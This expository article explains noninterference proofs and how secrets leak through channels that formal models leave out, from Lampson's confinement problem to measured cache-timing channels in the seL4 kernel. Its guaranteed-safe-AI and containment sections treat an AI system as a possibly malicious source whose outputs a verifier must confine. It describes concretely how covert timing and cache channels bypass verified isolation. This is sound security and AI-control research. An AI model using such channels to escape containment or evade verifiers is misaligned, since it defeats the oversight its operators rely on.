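# Physical side channels and the level at which noninterference proofs hold

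## Noninterference, side channels and world models

A system shared by several parties has the property of noninterference when nothing that one party does or knows affects what another can observe. Computer scientists formulated the property in the early 1980s to define what it means for a computer system to keep information secret, and they have since proved it of working software, including the core of an operating system. Every such proof is about a mathematical model that leaves out parts of the real system. Attackers have recovered secret keys by measuring how long a computation took, how much power a chip drew, what electromagnetic signal it gave off and even what noise it made, and most of the models used in the proofs included none of these quantities. Some AI safety researchers now want similar proofs that an AI system's output will affect the world only in permitted ways.

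### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass on what its user gave it. In his setting, a customer wants to run somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. The service's owner may have built it to report that data back. Wrong output would give the customer evidence for a complaint, but the customer will generally not notice a leak.

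In the more obvious leaks on Lampson's list, the service keeps the data until its owner next calls it, writes the data to a file in the owner's directory, or sends a message to a process that the owner controls. Other leaks use things that nobody built for communication. The owner must get a copy of the bill, and the service can encode data in the charges, though a strict format for bills cuts this to a few bits or tens of bits. The service can also use file locks if the operating system refuses to let one program write to a file that another is reading. It opens a file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero, and the owner's program reads the bit by checking whether its own attempt to open the file fails. No data enters the file, and with two more files serving as clocks the pair can send a steady stream of bits. Finally, the service can vary how much it computes or how often it fetches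 memory pages from disk, and a program running alongside can detect the changes in the machine's speed. That channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code makes it reliable however small the effect is, provided it is not zero.

A program that keeps no memory between calls and is not allowed to call other programs cannot leak in these ways. Lampson thought this rule quite impractical, since even input, output and paging involve the operating system. The operating system therefore has to be trustworthy, which means its designers must enumerate every possible channel and block each one. He expected the number of channels to be surprisingly large but finite, and doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. His examples covered the full range of possibilities he could think of, but did not include power consumption, electromagnetic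 radiation or sound. For channels that are too difficult to close, he suggested bounding their capacity, the greatest rate at which they can carry information.

### Two runs that differ only in the secret

A list of channels includes only those its author thought of. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) starts instead from what must not happen. One group of users, working with a certain set of commands, is noninterfering with a second group if what the first group does with those commands has no effect on what the second group can see. A security policy is a set of such statements, and verifying a system means proving them about a model of it. Because the definition mentions no mechanism, any effect on what the second group sees counts as interference, and nobody has to foresee whether a leak would occur through a file, a lock or a bill.

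*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) presents the definition as an experiment with two sequences of actions. The first is any sequence of actions on the machine, and the second is the same sequence with everything the first party did deleted. The system is secure if the second party cannot tell, from any output it receives, which of the two sequences the machine has processed.

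A variant that is often more convenient for secrets compares two runs of the machine. Both runs start from the same state except for the value of the secret, and the observer does the same things in each. If the observer's two records are identical for every pair of secret values, then no information about the secret has reached the observer. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe the same aim as preventing an attacker who watches the system's output from working out its secret input.

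Suppose Ann and Ben have accounts on one machine, and Ann has a secret bit. Ben can list his own files and ask how much disk space is free. Ann's program creates a large temporary file if her bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Ben's request returns 400 free megabytes in the first case and 500 in the second. His screens differ, so Ann interferes with Ben, even though he never opened her files and every access check worked as intended. The administrator then gives each user a fixed quota and changes the command to report only the user's own share. Now Ben's screens match in both cases, whatever he types, and one could prove it.

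But Ann's program also runs longer when her bit is 1, so Ben, who is waiting for the processor, gets his answer half a second later. If the model counts only the text on Ben's screen as his observations, it omits this delay. The proof is still correct, but Ben can learn the bit by timing his answer with a wristwatch.

Goguen and Meseguer's model gives each user an output in each state of the machine. They remark that users can presumably get information in other ways, outside the system, which they do not attempt to describe. Later formal treatments use an observation function to define explicitly what the observer sees of a run.

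### Kinds of channel

An unintended path is a covert channel when a sender inside the system uses it on purpose, as Lampson's service does. In a side channel, the system leaks through an unintended effect of innocent operation, and the attacker only has to watch. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a customer's program in a public cloud, with an attacker's program running on the same physical machine. A covert channel is the worst case for the rate of leakage because its two ends cooperate. A defence that closes a path completely against a cooperating sender therefore also protects an unwitting victim, whereas a defence designed for innocent programs may fail against a malicious one.

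Ge and colleagues warn that an ingenious attacker may turn the mechanism of a covert channel into a side channel. In the Spectre attacks, the adversary caused fragments of innocent code to run speculatively, before the processor had determined whether it would need their results, and those fragments acted as the channel's sender.

A storage channel, such as Lampson's file lock, carries information in stored values. A timing channel, such as Ben's half second, carries it in the timing of events. (Lampson reserved the word "covert" for paths such as system load and counted storage separately; later authors apply it to both.) *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) cites Wray's 1991 observation that the distinction has more to do with how someone exploits a channel than with anything fundamental. The distinction still matters for proofs,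 because models of software routinely include stored values but most have no clock.

Buckley and colleagues also list physical channels, such as temperature, power draw, and electromagnetic and acoustic emanation. They exclude these from their proof because exploiting them generally requires access to the machine, or at least proximity to it. This is reasonable for operating system developers, since an operating system has little control over who stands next to the computer. However, it means that even a proof about timing can leave out leaks from the physical machine.

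### Levels of description

Whether a model contains a given path depends on the model's abstraction level, which is the set of quantities it represents. For a computer, the levels are roughly as follows, from the top down.

| Abstraction level | Quantities in the model | Example of a leak at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Variables, inputs, outputs | The program copies a secret into a public variable |
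| Instruction set | Registers, memory addresses, machine instructions | A secret stays in a register when another program takes over |
| Microarchitecture | Contents of caches and predictors, clock cycles | A slow memory access betrays what another program used |
| Circuit | Gates, wires, changes from 0 to 1 and back | The number of wires that change depends on the secret |
| Physical quantities | Voltage, current, fields, heat, sound | A probe near the chip picks up a signal that varies with the secret |

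The instruction set is the list of machine instructions and their effects that programmers rely on. The microarchitecture consists of the caches, predictors and other processor parts that the instruction set hides from programs. A cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data. An instruction that loads a number returns the same number whether or not the cache holds it, so a model at the instruction-set level can leave the cache out. But the load is faster when the cache holds the number. An attacker can fill the cache with their own data, let the victim run, and then time their own loads. A slow load means that the victim's activity has pushed the attacker's data out of that part of the cache, which reveals something about the addresses the victim used.

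Buckley and colleagues explain that instruction set specifications deliberately leave out details such as caches, so that the same program can run on different processors and manufacturers remain free to optimise. This omission also removes the timing channel from the programmer's model.

Goguen and Meseguer proposed proving that a high-level specification satisfies a policy, and then proving that a lower-level machine implements the specification correctly, if necessary through several models in between. The modern form of the second step is refinement, a proof that an implementation shows only behaviours that its specification allows. For seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the chain of models runs from abstract statements of security, through a specification of the individual system calls and the C code, to the binary program. The chain ends with a formal description of the instruction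 set, which gives the binary its meaning.

### Protection in the other direction

The same property that prevents leaks also expresses integrity when read in the other direction, where it means that an untrusted source must not change a protected variable. The test again compares two runs. An untrusted program behaves differently in each, and the protected variable, say the dose setting of an infusion pump, must have the same value in both. *Security Policies and Security Models* gives an example, a policy under which the commands that alter users' permissions have no effect unless one designated security officer issues them.

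*A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* treats secrecy and integrity within one ordering of information, in which public data lie below secret data and trusted data lie below untrusted data. Information may flow only upwards, so public data may influence secret data and trusted data may influence untrusted data, but not the reverse. This rule keeps untrusted components from influencing trusted data, but it does not cover everything people mean by integrity, since a bug in a trusted program can ruin a dose setting without any outside influence.

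### Guaranteed safe AI

The suspect component could also be an AI system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing cannot give high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss failures. They propose a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's output affects the outside world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the output meets the specification and provides a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. In one of their examples, the task is to screen genetic sequences before a laboratory makes them. The specification rules out sequences that could be used to produce pathogens or toxins, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the guarantee is that the risk from a given sequence stays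 below a set bound. No output reaches the world until the verifier has approved it, so the AI system is in roughly the same position as Lampson's service.

The guarantee holds relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them conservatively. The model need not be a complete model of the world, and how much detail is enough depends on the specification and on how the system is used. A sound overapproximation allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more, so whatever is impossible in the model is impossible in reality. The difficulty is in identifying which effects are relevant. A disturbance in a memory chip can change a stored verdict, so the chip's supply voltage can matter to the screening of genetic sequences even though it looks irrelevant.

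Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware, and they favour a hierarchy of proofs that reaches down to sensors, memory devices and processors. Near the top of their scale of world models are formally verified sound abstractions of the laws of physics, an approach they call very ambitious. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such abstractions in its research agenda and describes them as still challenging to construct. Researchers disagree about whether adequate world models are feasible at all. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) instead points to methods by which agents learn a world model with a measurable abstraction error. Measuring this error is useful, but the measurement can only compare recorded quantities.

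Narrower guarantees already exist. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that PocketFlow, a minimal software framework through which language models act, lets through only the effects that a stated policy permits. The proof treats the AI as a source that may emit any action from a fixed set of types, so the result holds regardless of the AI's capabilities or goals. It assumes that every external effect passes through the modeled interface. Effects that arise through the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware lie outside the guarantee, and Moon and Varshney leave them to other means of isolation.

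Any computer that produces, checks or carries out an AI system's output takes time, draws current and warms up. In most world models, time, current and temperature would be omitted variables, which are real quantities that the model does not represent. If a proof shows that an output leaves every protected variable in the model as it should be, what does it show about the quantities that the model omits?

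## How a correct proof can miss a leak

If a model omits a quantity, a proof about the model extends to that quantity only when the quantities in the model determine it. To state this precisely, we need a definition of noninterference that explicitly mentions the observer.

### The observer in the definition

Take a deterministic program, which always does the same thing on the same inputs, and give it a public input *l* and a secret *h*. Write run(*l*, *h*) for everything the model records about the run on those inputs. The observation function obs picks out the part of this record that the observer sees. The program is noninterfering for that observer if, for every public input *l* and all secrets *h* and *h′*,

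obs(run(*l*, *h*)) = obs(run(*l*, *h′*)).

An equivalent condition is that some function *f* gives the observation from the public input alone, so that obs(run(*l*, *h*)) = *f*(*l*). The observer could then predict the whole record, so seeing it reveals nothing about *h*. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala prefer this version in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) because it lets them reason about one run at a time.

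Whoever writes the model chooses obs. *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (Murray, Matichuk et al.) gives each party a view of the system's state. The view covers what the party can read directly, and may also include internal data that the kernel might legitimately reveal to it. *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (2013) describes weaker attackers, who learn only some property of the public output, such as whether a number is even.

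Noninterference can cover side channels without a new definition. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) explains that the model is extended so that each step of a program also records what it leaks. The record must then not depend on secrets. If the record is the total amount of some resource used, such as time, this requirement is called the constant-resource policy.

Now compare two observers of the same program. Suppose the record of the coarser one can be worked out from the record of the more detailed one, so that coarse(*r*) = *g*(obs(*r*)) for some function *g*. If the program is noninterfering for the detailed observer, the detailed records of any two runs that differ only in the secret are equal. Applying *g* to equal records gives equal results, so the program is noninterfering for the coarser observer too. The argument still works if *g* also uses the public input, which is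 the same in both runs, or adds random noise that does not depend on the secret. (With noise, the two records have the same probability distribution, though they may differ on a particular occasion.)

The converse is false, because *g* may throw away exactly the part of the record that varies with the secret.

### A loop that returns zero

Let *h* be a whole number from 0 to 15, and consider this program, which has no public input:

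```
count = 0
while count < h:
    count = count + 1
return 0
```

If the observer sees only the returned value, obs(run(*h*)) is 0 for all sixteen secrets, so the program is provably noninterfering.

One can prove the theorem by unwinding, a technique that Barthe credits to later work by Goguen and Meseguer, instead of going through the sixteen cases. Two states of the machine are equivalent if the observer cannot tell them apart. The prover shows that each single step either takes equivalent states to equivalent states or leaves the machine in a state equivalent to the one before. Each round of the loop changes only a counter that the observer cannot see, so it leaves the machine in an equivalent state. If the observer also has a clock, every round changes something visible, and the proof fails at that step.

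Suppose the program takes 10 + 5*h* cycles. An observer who measures *t* cycles can compute *h* = (*t* − 10)/5. The sixteen secrets give sixteen different times, from 10 to 85 cycles, so one exact measurement reveals all 4 bits, and a less precise clock reveals less. The table assumes that all sixteen secrets are equally likely and that the clock starts with the program.

| What the observer sees | Different observations | Bits learned from one run |
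|---|---|---|
| Returned value | 1 | 0 |
| Returned value and a clock that ticks every 100 cycles | 1 | 0 |
| Returned value and a clock that ticks every 20 cycles | 5 | 2.25 |
| Returned value and exact number of cycles | 16 | 4 |

The clock with 100-cycle ticks reveals nothing about *h* if it starts when the run does, since every run ends before the first tick. But if the ticks fall at random relative to the start, a run of *t* cycles contains a tick with probability *t*/100, which is 10% for *h* = 0 and 85% for *h* = 15. An attacker who can repeat the run a few thousand times with the same secret can estimate this probability well enough to recover *h*. The zero in the second row therefore depends on how the observer's clock is aligned with the run, a detail that is easy to leave out of a model.

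A model without a clock can also detect this leak. Conoly and colleagues use a leakage trace, which lists the address of every memory access and the outcome of every branch. For the loop, the trace contains *h* tests that succeed and one that fails, so it varies with the secret and the program is insecure in this model. If a program's trace does not vary with the secret, the result for coarser observers extends the guarantee to running time, provided that the trace and the public input determine the running time. They do not determine it on a processor that multiplies small numbers faster than large ones, so no suitable *g* exists. Barthe notes that some versions of the policy therefore add operand sizes to the trace for such instructions.

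Making the loop run 15 rounds for every secret fixes the running time at 85 cycles. Stopping after *h* rounds and leaving the processor idle until cycle 85 does the same. An observer with only a clock cannot distinguish the two programs. But if the processor draws less current when idle, someone who records the current can see when the second program stopped working and so learn *h*.

### Errors, false assumptions and stronger observers

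When a verified system leaks, people often conclude that the proof was wrong. Sometimes it was, and sometimes the specification did not express what was intended. Conoly and colleagues describe a specification under which a program may leak a username but not a passphrase. It requires a single function that predicts the leakage from the username, whatever the passphrase is. If one changes the order of the quantifiers so that each passphrase may have its own prediction function, the function for a given passphrase can return that passphrase. The program may then leak everything and still meet the specification. A proof checker would accept a proof of this useless theorem. Conoly and colleagues also report that their own first model of memory allocation unintentionally implied that two allocations with no leakage between them always received the same address.

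In other cases the theorem states the intended property, but the hardware model is inaccurate. Suppose the model gives every round of the padded loop exactly 5 cycles, but the real processor takes 4 cycles for some rounds, depending on the secret. The model correctly includes time, but with the wrong values. Rechecking the proof would not uncover this, but measuring the processor might.

The original loop with its exact clock shows a third kind of failure. As with Ben's wristwatch, the proof is correct, but the observer sees more than obs includes. Finding this failure requires asking what else an attacker could measure, because even a million measurements of the returned value would not reveal it.

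The last two failures have different remedies, although one could fairly call them the same failure, since a claim that the real system is secure also assumes that obs covers everything the attacker can see. If the cycle count is wrong, the model has to be corrected, and the program may turn out to be secure as it stands. If the attacker sees more than obs covers, the model needs a new quantity and a new theorem about it, and often the program or hardware has to change too. In *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) ask what value proofs about software deliver to its users. To those users, all three failures look alike because each one leaks the secret.

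### How refinement can open a channel

A leak can also appear in the step from one model to another, even when the observer sees the same things in both. Proving security for an abstract specification and then refining it to the real program saves much work. For seL4, Murray and colleagues estimated that reasoning about the specification took a tenth of the effort of reasoning about the implementation. But refinement does not generally preserve noninterference.

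Buckley and colleagues give the example of a function that is meant to generate random numbers and is specified to return any integer. This specification is nondeterministic, meaning it allows several results for the same input, so the equation between two runs no longer applies directly. A natural substitute is to require that the set of possible observations be the same for every secret. The specification meets this requirement, since the set is always all the integers. A programmer then implements the function by returning the secret, *h*. Because *h* is an integer, the specification allows this, and the implementation is a valid refinement. But the only possible result is now *h*, so the set of possible observations is different for each secret.

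Refinement preserves properties that each trace satisfies on its own, but it can break security properties of the kind McLean (1994) studies in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*. McLean represents a system as a set of traces, each of which records the inputs and outputs of one possible run, and a refinement as a subset of those traces. If an output equals the sum of two inputs in every trace of the specification, it does so in every trace of a refinement. The security properties require that whatever the observer sees is also possible with other secret inputs, and a refinement can remove the traces that provide those alternatives. In McLean's example, a system that allows every behaviour is secure, but one of its refinements repeats each secret input as the next public output.

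Implementation details can introduce new channels, but McLean adds in a footnote that eliminating some of a system's possible outputs can also turn a channel of zero capacity into one that carries information.

Jacob showed in 1989 that an implementation can be consistent with a specification without preserving its information-flow security, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts. The result became known as the refinement paradox. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be too strong a word, because refinement is meant to preserve the properties that a specification describes, while the range of behaviours a specification leaves open is a property of the specification itself.

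A refinement can leak information without returning the secret outright. Mantel (2001), in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, starts from a system with two public events and one secret event, each of which may happen at most once, in any order. The designer then allows the second public event only after the first public event or the secret one. Although this looks like an ordinary sequencing decision, anyone who sees the second public event without the first now knows that the secret event has happened.

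### Two repairs and their costs

One fix is to make the specification deterministic in everything the observer sees. If it allows exactly one observation for each public input, and the same one for every secret, a refinement has no alternatives to remove. The seL4 project did this for its confidentiality proof. The program must still produce an observation, so Murray and colleagues assume an existing proof that every system call finishes.

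The drawback is that the specification must define every choice that could affect the observer and include all the information each choice depends on. Parts that were deliberately vague have to become more concrete, which is sometimes impossible. Buckley and colleagues needed to reason about the order in which a processor accesses memory, but instruction set specifications leave that order out.

The other repair is to keep the nondeterminism and prove security for every way of resolving it. Taken literally, this again requires a deterministic specification, because if a specification allows two different observations for one public input, some implementation will show one when a secret bit is 0 and the other when it is 1, which leaks the bit. The literal version also raises false alarms. Murray and Lowe, in *On Refinement-Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions*, consider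 a trusted component surrounded by hostile ones that the model leaves unrefined. Some refinements of the whole system could not be built from such components, so a property that compares two behaviours can fail on a pair that no single real system would show.

A more useful version restricts what the choices may depend on. Conoly and colleagues work with Bedrock2, a language similar to C, in which the compiler chooses the memory address of a temporary array. A program that swaps two entries of such an array leaks the address, because memory addresses appear in the leakage trace. The source program does not fix the address, so the leakage is not a function of public inputs, even though it need not involve a secret. They therefore introduce an oracle, an unspecified function that returns each address based on what the program has leaked so far. The oracle can depend on the secret only through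 what has already leaked. The program is secure if the oracle and the public values determine its leakage. Equivalently, for any oracle, two runs with the same oracle and public values must produce the same trace, even if their secrets differ.

For the random-number function, this approach makes the specification "return any integer, chosen without looking at the secret", which rules out copying the secret. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what each choice may depend on, and whoever resolves the choice has to follow that decision. In Bedrock2, the contents of newly allocated memory may depend on anything, including recently deleted secrets, so the programmer must avoid leaking those contents. The compiler must ensure that addresses depend only on what has already leaked.

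When nobody knows enough to describe how the choices are made, it may still be possible to bound their effects. Buckley and colleagues predict a set of memory addresses that a program might touch and require security for every sequence of accesses within that set. The set can safely include more than the program touches, such as a whole table when the program reads one entry, as long as the set stays inside the program's own part of memory.

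Other researchers have changed the choices or the refinement steps instead. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) replaces the free choice of a public value with a coin flip, so copying the secret is no longer a valid refinement. Mantel defines operations that take the transitions a designer wants to remove and either remove more or keep some of them, so that the system remains secure. The result may not be exactly the system the designer intended. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines refinement so that it must carry the unwinding conditions from the abstract model to the concrete one.

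### What a compiler has to preserve

A compiler usually counts as correct if the machine instructions it produces refine the source program's input and output behaviour, but this standard does not cover leakage.

Suppose a program adds up the first *h* entries of a public table and keeps the total secret. To hide *h*, it always reads 15 entries, multiplying the ones it needs by 1 and the rest by 0. A compiler that detects that the multiplications by 0 don't affect the total may stop the loop after *h* rounds. The total is still correct, but the running time now reveals *h*. Barthe notes that mainstream compilers break such protections, mainly by introducing branches.

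To rule this out, it is enough that the leakage of the compiled program be a function of the leakage of the source program. For each program *p* there must be a function γ, which may depend on *p* but not on the secret, such that

target leakage = γ(source leakage).

The source trace corresponds to a detailed observer's record, and the target trace to a coarser observer's. Two runs with equal source traces must have equal target traces, so security carries over from source to target. In the example, the source trace is the same for all secrets but the target trace varies with the secret, so no function γ maps source traces to target traces, and the optimisation is forbidden.

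*Control-flow Flattening Preserves the Constant-Time Policy (Extended Version)* (2020) uses a weaker definition, which only requires a compiler to turn every secure program into another secure program. The version with γ is also useful for programs that are meant to leak a little. Conoly and colleagues give the example of a login program that branches on whether the password is correct. Its leakage depends on the username and whether the attempt matched, but on nothing else about the password. With γ, the same limit holds for the compiled program.

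Conoly and colleagues construct γ by following the source program through its execution. They can work out which instructions the compiled program executes and what each one leaks without knowing the secrets, because the source trace records which way each branch went. If the compiler also chooses addresses, γ may use the compiled program's oracle, and another function must translate that oracle back into one for the source program. This second condition protects printed values as well as leakage, but it excludes some optimisations. For example, the compiler cannot move a random choice past a memory access if the choice would then depend on the address accessed. A looser condition allows this reordering but protects only the leakage trace.

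Barthe cites machine-checked proofs for two whole compilers, Jasmin and a slightly modified version of CompCert, and calls it perhaps surprising that existing verified compilers mostly preserve the property already. Conoly and colleagues found that the Bedrock2 compiler also preserves it without changes. Their theorems end at machine code for RISC-V, an open instruction set. In their model, a load leaks its address, a conditional branch leaks its outcome, and an addition leaks nothing about the numbers added. If a chip added some numbers faster than others, its running time would not depend only on the machine-code trace, and the theorems would not cover that leak.

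## The seL4 kernel and the timing channels outside its proof

Some of the researchers who worked on seL4's security proof also measured how much the kernel leaks through channels that the proof did not cover. For other verified systems, people can usually only guess the size of such leaks.

### The 2013 theorem

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. Earlier results of this kind applied to hand-written models of a kernel, which might not match the code. For seL4, an existing refinement proof connected the model to the C code, so a programming error in that code could not invalidate the theorem.

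The kernel divides a machine into partitions, each with its own programs and memory, and gives them fixed turns on the processor. Whoever configures the machine decides which partitions may send information to which. This policy can be intransitive, meaning that A may send to B and B to C although A may not send to C directly. For example, a partition with confidential files may pass them to an encryption program, which may write to the network, but the partition may not send the files to the network directly.

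For any partition *p* and number of steps *n*, the policy and the schedule determine which partitions could legitimately get information to *p* within *n* steps. Under the theorem, if the machine starts in two states that agree on the contents of those partitions, the contents of *p* and the scheduler's own data, then *p* has the same contents in both runs after *n* steps, even if the states differ in everything else. This version of noninterference, called nonleakage, protects the contents of the other partitions but doesn't hide the fact that they ran. Hiding that would be pointless, since the schedule is fixed in advance and every partition may know it.

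Murray and colleagues assume a strong attacker: all programs that run after start-up are malicious, work together, and know the kernel's code and the configuration of the whole system. But they also assume that the machine is physically secure and has one processor, and that its hardware can be trusted.

The attempt to prove the theorem exposed several channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One involved capabilities, the tokens that give a program access to an object. The kernel deletes an object when a program deletes the last capability to it, so a partition that deleted its own capability might find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues therefore required an extra copy of every shared capability, stored where no partition can reach it, so the last one is never deleted. They also disabled all interrupts except the timer's,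 so device drivers have to poll their devices. The project took about 51 person-months, including about 23 spent making the specification more deterministic, which was necessary to avoid the refinement paradox.

### What the proof assumes

The 2013 proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code work correctly, and that no device writes to memory on its own. The project has since verified the binary program on some processor architectures, which removes the need to trust the compiler there.

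The model represents time only as a count of timer ticks, which every partition may know. A real partition can also learn from when its turn starts. If a program makes a system call just before its turn ends, the kernel may finish handling the call before it responds to the timer, so the next partition starts late. Murray and colleagues knew about this delay and about the channels through shared caches, but left both to other methods. They argued that on modern commodity hardware one could at best reduce the capacity of such channels.

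The proof can also miss ordinary storage channels, which do not depend on timing. Suppose someone adapts seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forgets to clear them when switching partitions. One partition could then leave a message in these registers for the next. Murray and colleagues point out that the proof might still hold, because the model does not include the registers.

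seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the project's current assumptions. One is that the binary-level model of the hardware captures all relevant information channels, which the document says is known to be false. The confidentiality theorem remains valid, but it covers only channels visible in the model, which include all storage channels inside the kernel but no timing channels.

The developers need this assumption only for confidentiality. Their separate integrity proof, which limits what each program can change, does not need it, because a program that only measures a delay changes nothing that belongs to anyone else. But integrity still depends on the hardware behaving as modeled, which requires that nobody tampers with it and that it runs within its operating conditions. Temperature and supply voltage therefore matter to the integrity proof too, although neither is a variable in it.

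### How to measure a channel

In *The Last Mile* (2014), Cock, Ge and colleagues considered a proof about timing to be out of reach even for an operating system as small as seL4. They measured the timing channels instead, collecting about 2,000 hours of observations over a year.

The main experiment used two programs that took turns on the same processor core and shared no memory. The sender transmitted a number by accessing that many cache lines (blocks of a few dozen bytes), which pushed the receiver's data out of the cache. The receiver then worked through an array as large as the cache and counted the lines it accessed before its turn ended. The more lines the sender had pushed out, the more often the receiver had to wait for main memory, and the lower its count was.

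The receiver needs a clock to measure its progress, and the kernel's scheduler unintentionally provides one by interrupting the running program every millisecond. A helper thread reads the receiver's counter between interruptions. Removing the receiver's access to other clocks would therefore not stop it.

Cock and colleagues repeated this many times for every possible input and arranged the results in a channel matrix. Each column stands for an input *i*, the number of lines the sender pushed out, and each row for an output *o*, the number of lines the receiver touched. The entry P(*o*|*i*) is the fraction of trials with input *i* that produced output *o*. For the Exynos4412, a Samsung processor released in 2012, the matrix had 32,768 columns and 45,000 rows.

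If all the columns are the same, the output reveals nothing about the input. If they differ, the capacity in bits per observation is

C = max over *q* of Σᵢ *q*(*i*) Σₒ P(*o*|*i*) log₂ [ P(*o*|*i*) / P(*o*) ],

where *q*(*i*) is how often the sender uses input *i*, and P(*o*) = Σᵢ *q*(*i*) P(*o*|*i*) is how often the receiver then sees output *o*. The double sum is the average amount the receiver learns from one observation, and the maximum assumes that the sender chooses its inputs as well as possible. For instance, if the sender has only two inputs and the receiver identifies each correctly 90% of the time, the capacity is 0.53 bits.

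On the Exynos4412, the channel's capacity was roughly 7 bits per observation. Each observation takes three one-millisecond turns, one for the sender and two for the receiver's threads, so there are 333 observations per second. This gives about 2,400 bits per second on a kernel with a machine-checked proof of confidentiality.

### Telling a weak channel from chance

Once a defence is in place, the columns look almost identical, and chance differences between them can look like a leak. With a perfect defence, for example, a receiver might see a high or a low count with equal probability whatever the sender does. In 100 trials of each of two inputs, it might still see a high count 53 times for one input and 48 times for the other. The formula would then give 0.0018 bits per observation, or 0.6 bits per second, although there is no channel.

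Cock and colleagues therefore calculated how much apparent capacity sampling error alone could produce. They averaged the columns of a measured matrix into a single distribution and used it to generate 1,000 artificial matrices, each with as many samples as the original. The true capacity of these matrices is zero because all their columns come from the same distribution. The largest apparent capacity among them is the threshold. If there were no channel, sampling error would push the measured capacity above this threshold only about one time in 1,000.

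A measurement below the threshold is inconclusive because a weaker channel may still exist, and weaker channels take longer to detect. Cock and colleagues estimated that finding a channel of 10 bits per second on the Exynos4412 would need 32,000 samples for each of the 32,768 inputs. At 3 milliseconds per sample, this would take more than a month of continuous measurement.

### Two defences on six processors

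The study tested two defences. The first, instruction-based scheduling, interrupts a program after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time. The receiver then learns nothing from the end of its turn except how far its own program has got. This defence works only if the receiver has no other clock.

The second is cache colouring. The address of a block of memory determines which part of a large cache can hold it, and the kernel controls some of the relevant address bits when it allocates memory. It can therefore divide memory into groups, called colours, that never compete for the same cache lines. The Exynos4412 has 16 colours, and the kernel can give some to the sender and others to the receiver. Colouring doesn't work for the small first-level caches, so the kernel empties those whenever it switches partitions.

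The table shows the capacities in bits per second. The last column gives the threshold for sampling error in the cache colouring experiment.

| Processor, year of release | No defence | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31, 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| E6550, 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 | 42 |
| DM3730, 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| AM3358, 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
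| iMX.6, 2011 | 2,100 | not measured | 12 | 6.3 |
| Exynos4412, 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 | 15 |

Both defences helped a great deal, but colouring left a detectable channel on every processor, and the more complex processors generally leaked more. Instruction-based scheduling was nearly perfect on the oldest chip but poor on the newest. The receiver's loop takes ten instructions per cache line, so it should have touched exactly 10,000 lines after 100,000 instructions, and on the simpler chips it did. On the Exynos4412, the interrupt arrived late. The processor seems to delay it until the instruction stream pauses, for example to wait for memory. Cache misses cause such waits, so the delay depended on what the sender had done to the cache.

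Part of the channel that remained after colouring on the Exynos4412 came from the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache for address translations that colouring does not divide. When the kernel also emptied the TLB at every switch, the capacity fell from 27 to 25 bits per second. Cock and colleagues could not find the source of the rest. At that rate, a malicious sender could in theory leak a 1,024-bit encryption key in a little over 40 seconds. An innocent program would probably leak much less, but the researchers could not be certain of that.

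### Receivers that nobody had planned

The figure of 5 bits per second for the AM3358 depends on what the receiver measures. When Cock and colleagues measured how many clock cycles the helper thread's waiting loop took, the capacity rose to 2,900 bits per second with the same defence in place. A shift of a few cycles in when the interruption came decided whether the loop stopped at once or ran on for a whole turn. This turned a tiny variation into a very large one and removed the noise that had hidden it. A measured capacity, like a proof, is therefore relative to an observation function, and a better receiver may extract more.

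The same data contained a channel that nobody had reported before. Programs on the AM3358 can read a cycle counter that appears to miss a cycle whenever the processor mispredicts a branch, and the sender can influence how often this happens. A receiver that compares the counter with the scheduler's regular interruptions can receive 1,100 bits per second. The kernel can close the channel by giving each program its own virtual counter.

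Adding random noise to the clocks can reduce a channel's capacity, but the amount required grows without limit as the desired capacity approaches zero, and the noise slows the whole system down. The internet already adds plenty of noise to response times, but this offers little protection. Cock and colleagues attacked a server in Sydney from Oregon, 12,000 kilometres away, using a version of the OpenSSL encryption library on the server that took slightly different times to reject two kinds of message. From a single response, the attacker could tell which message it was a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. From a machine next to the server, the attacker was right almost every time, but only 57% of the time when the operating system held every response back until a set time.

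### Time protection

Ge and colleagues developed these partial defences into a general design called time protection and built it into an experimental version of seL4. Two programs can affect each other's speed only through hardware they share. The kernel must therefore either give each security domain (a group of programs that the policy treats as one party) its own part of each shared hardware resource, or reset the resource before another domain uses it.

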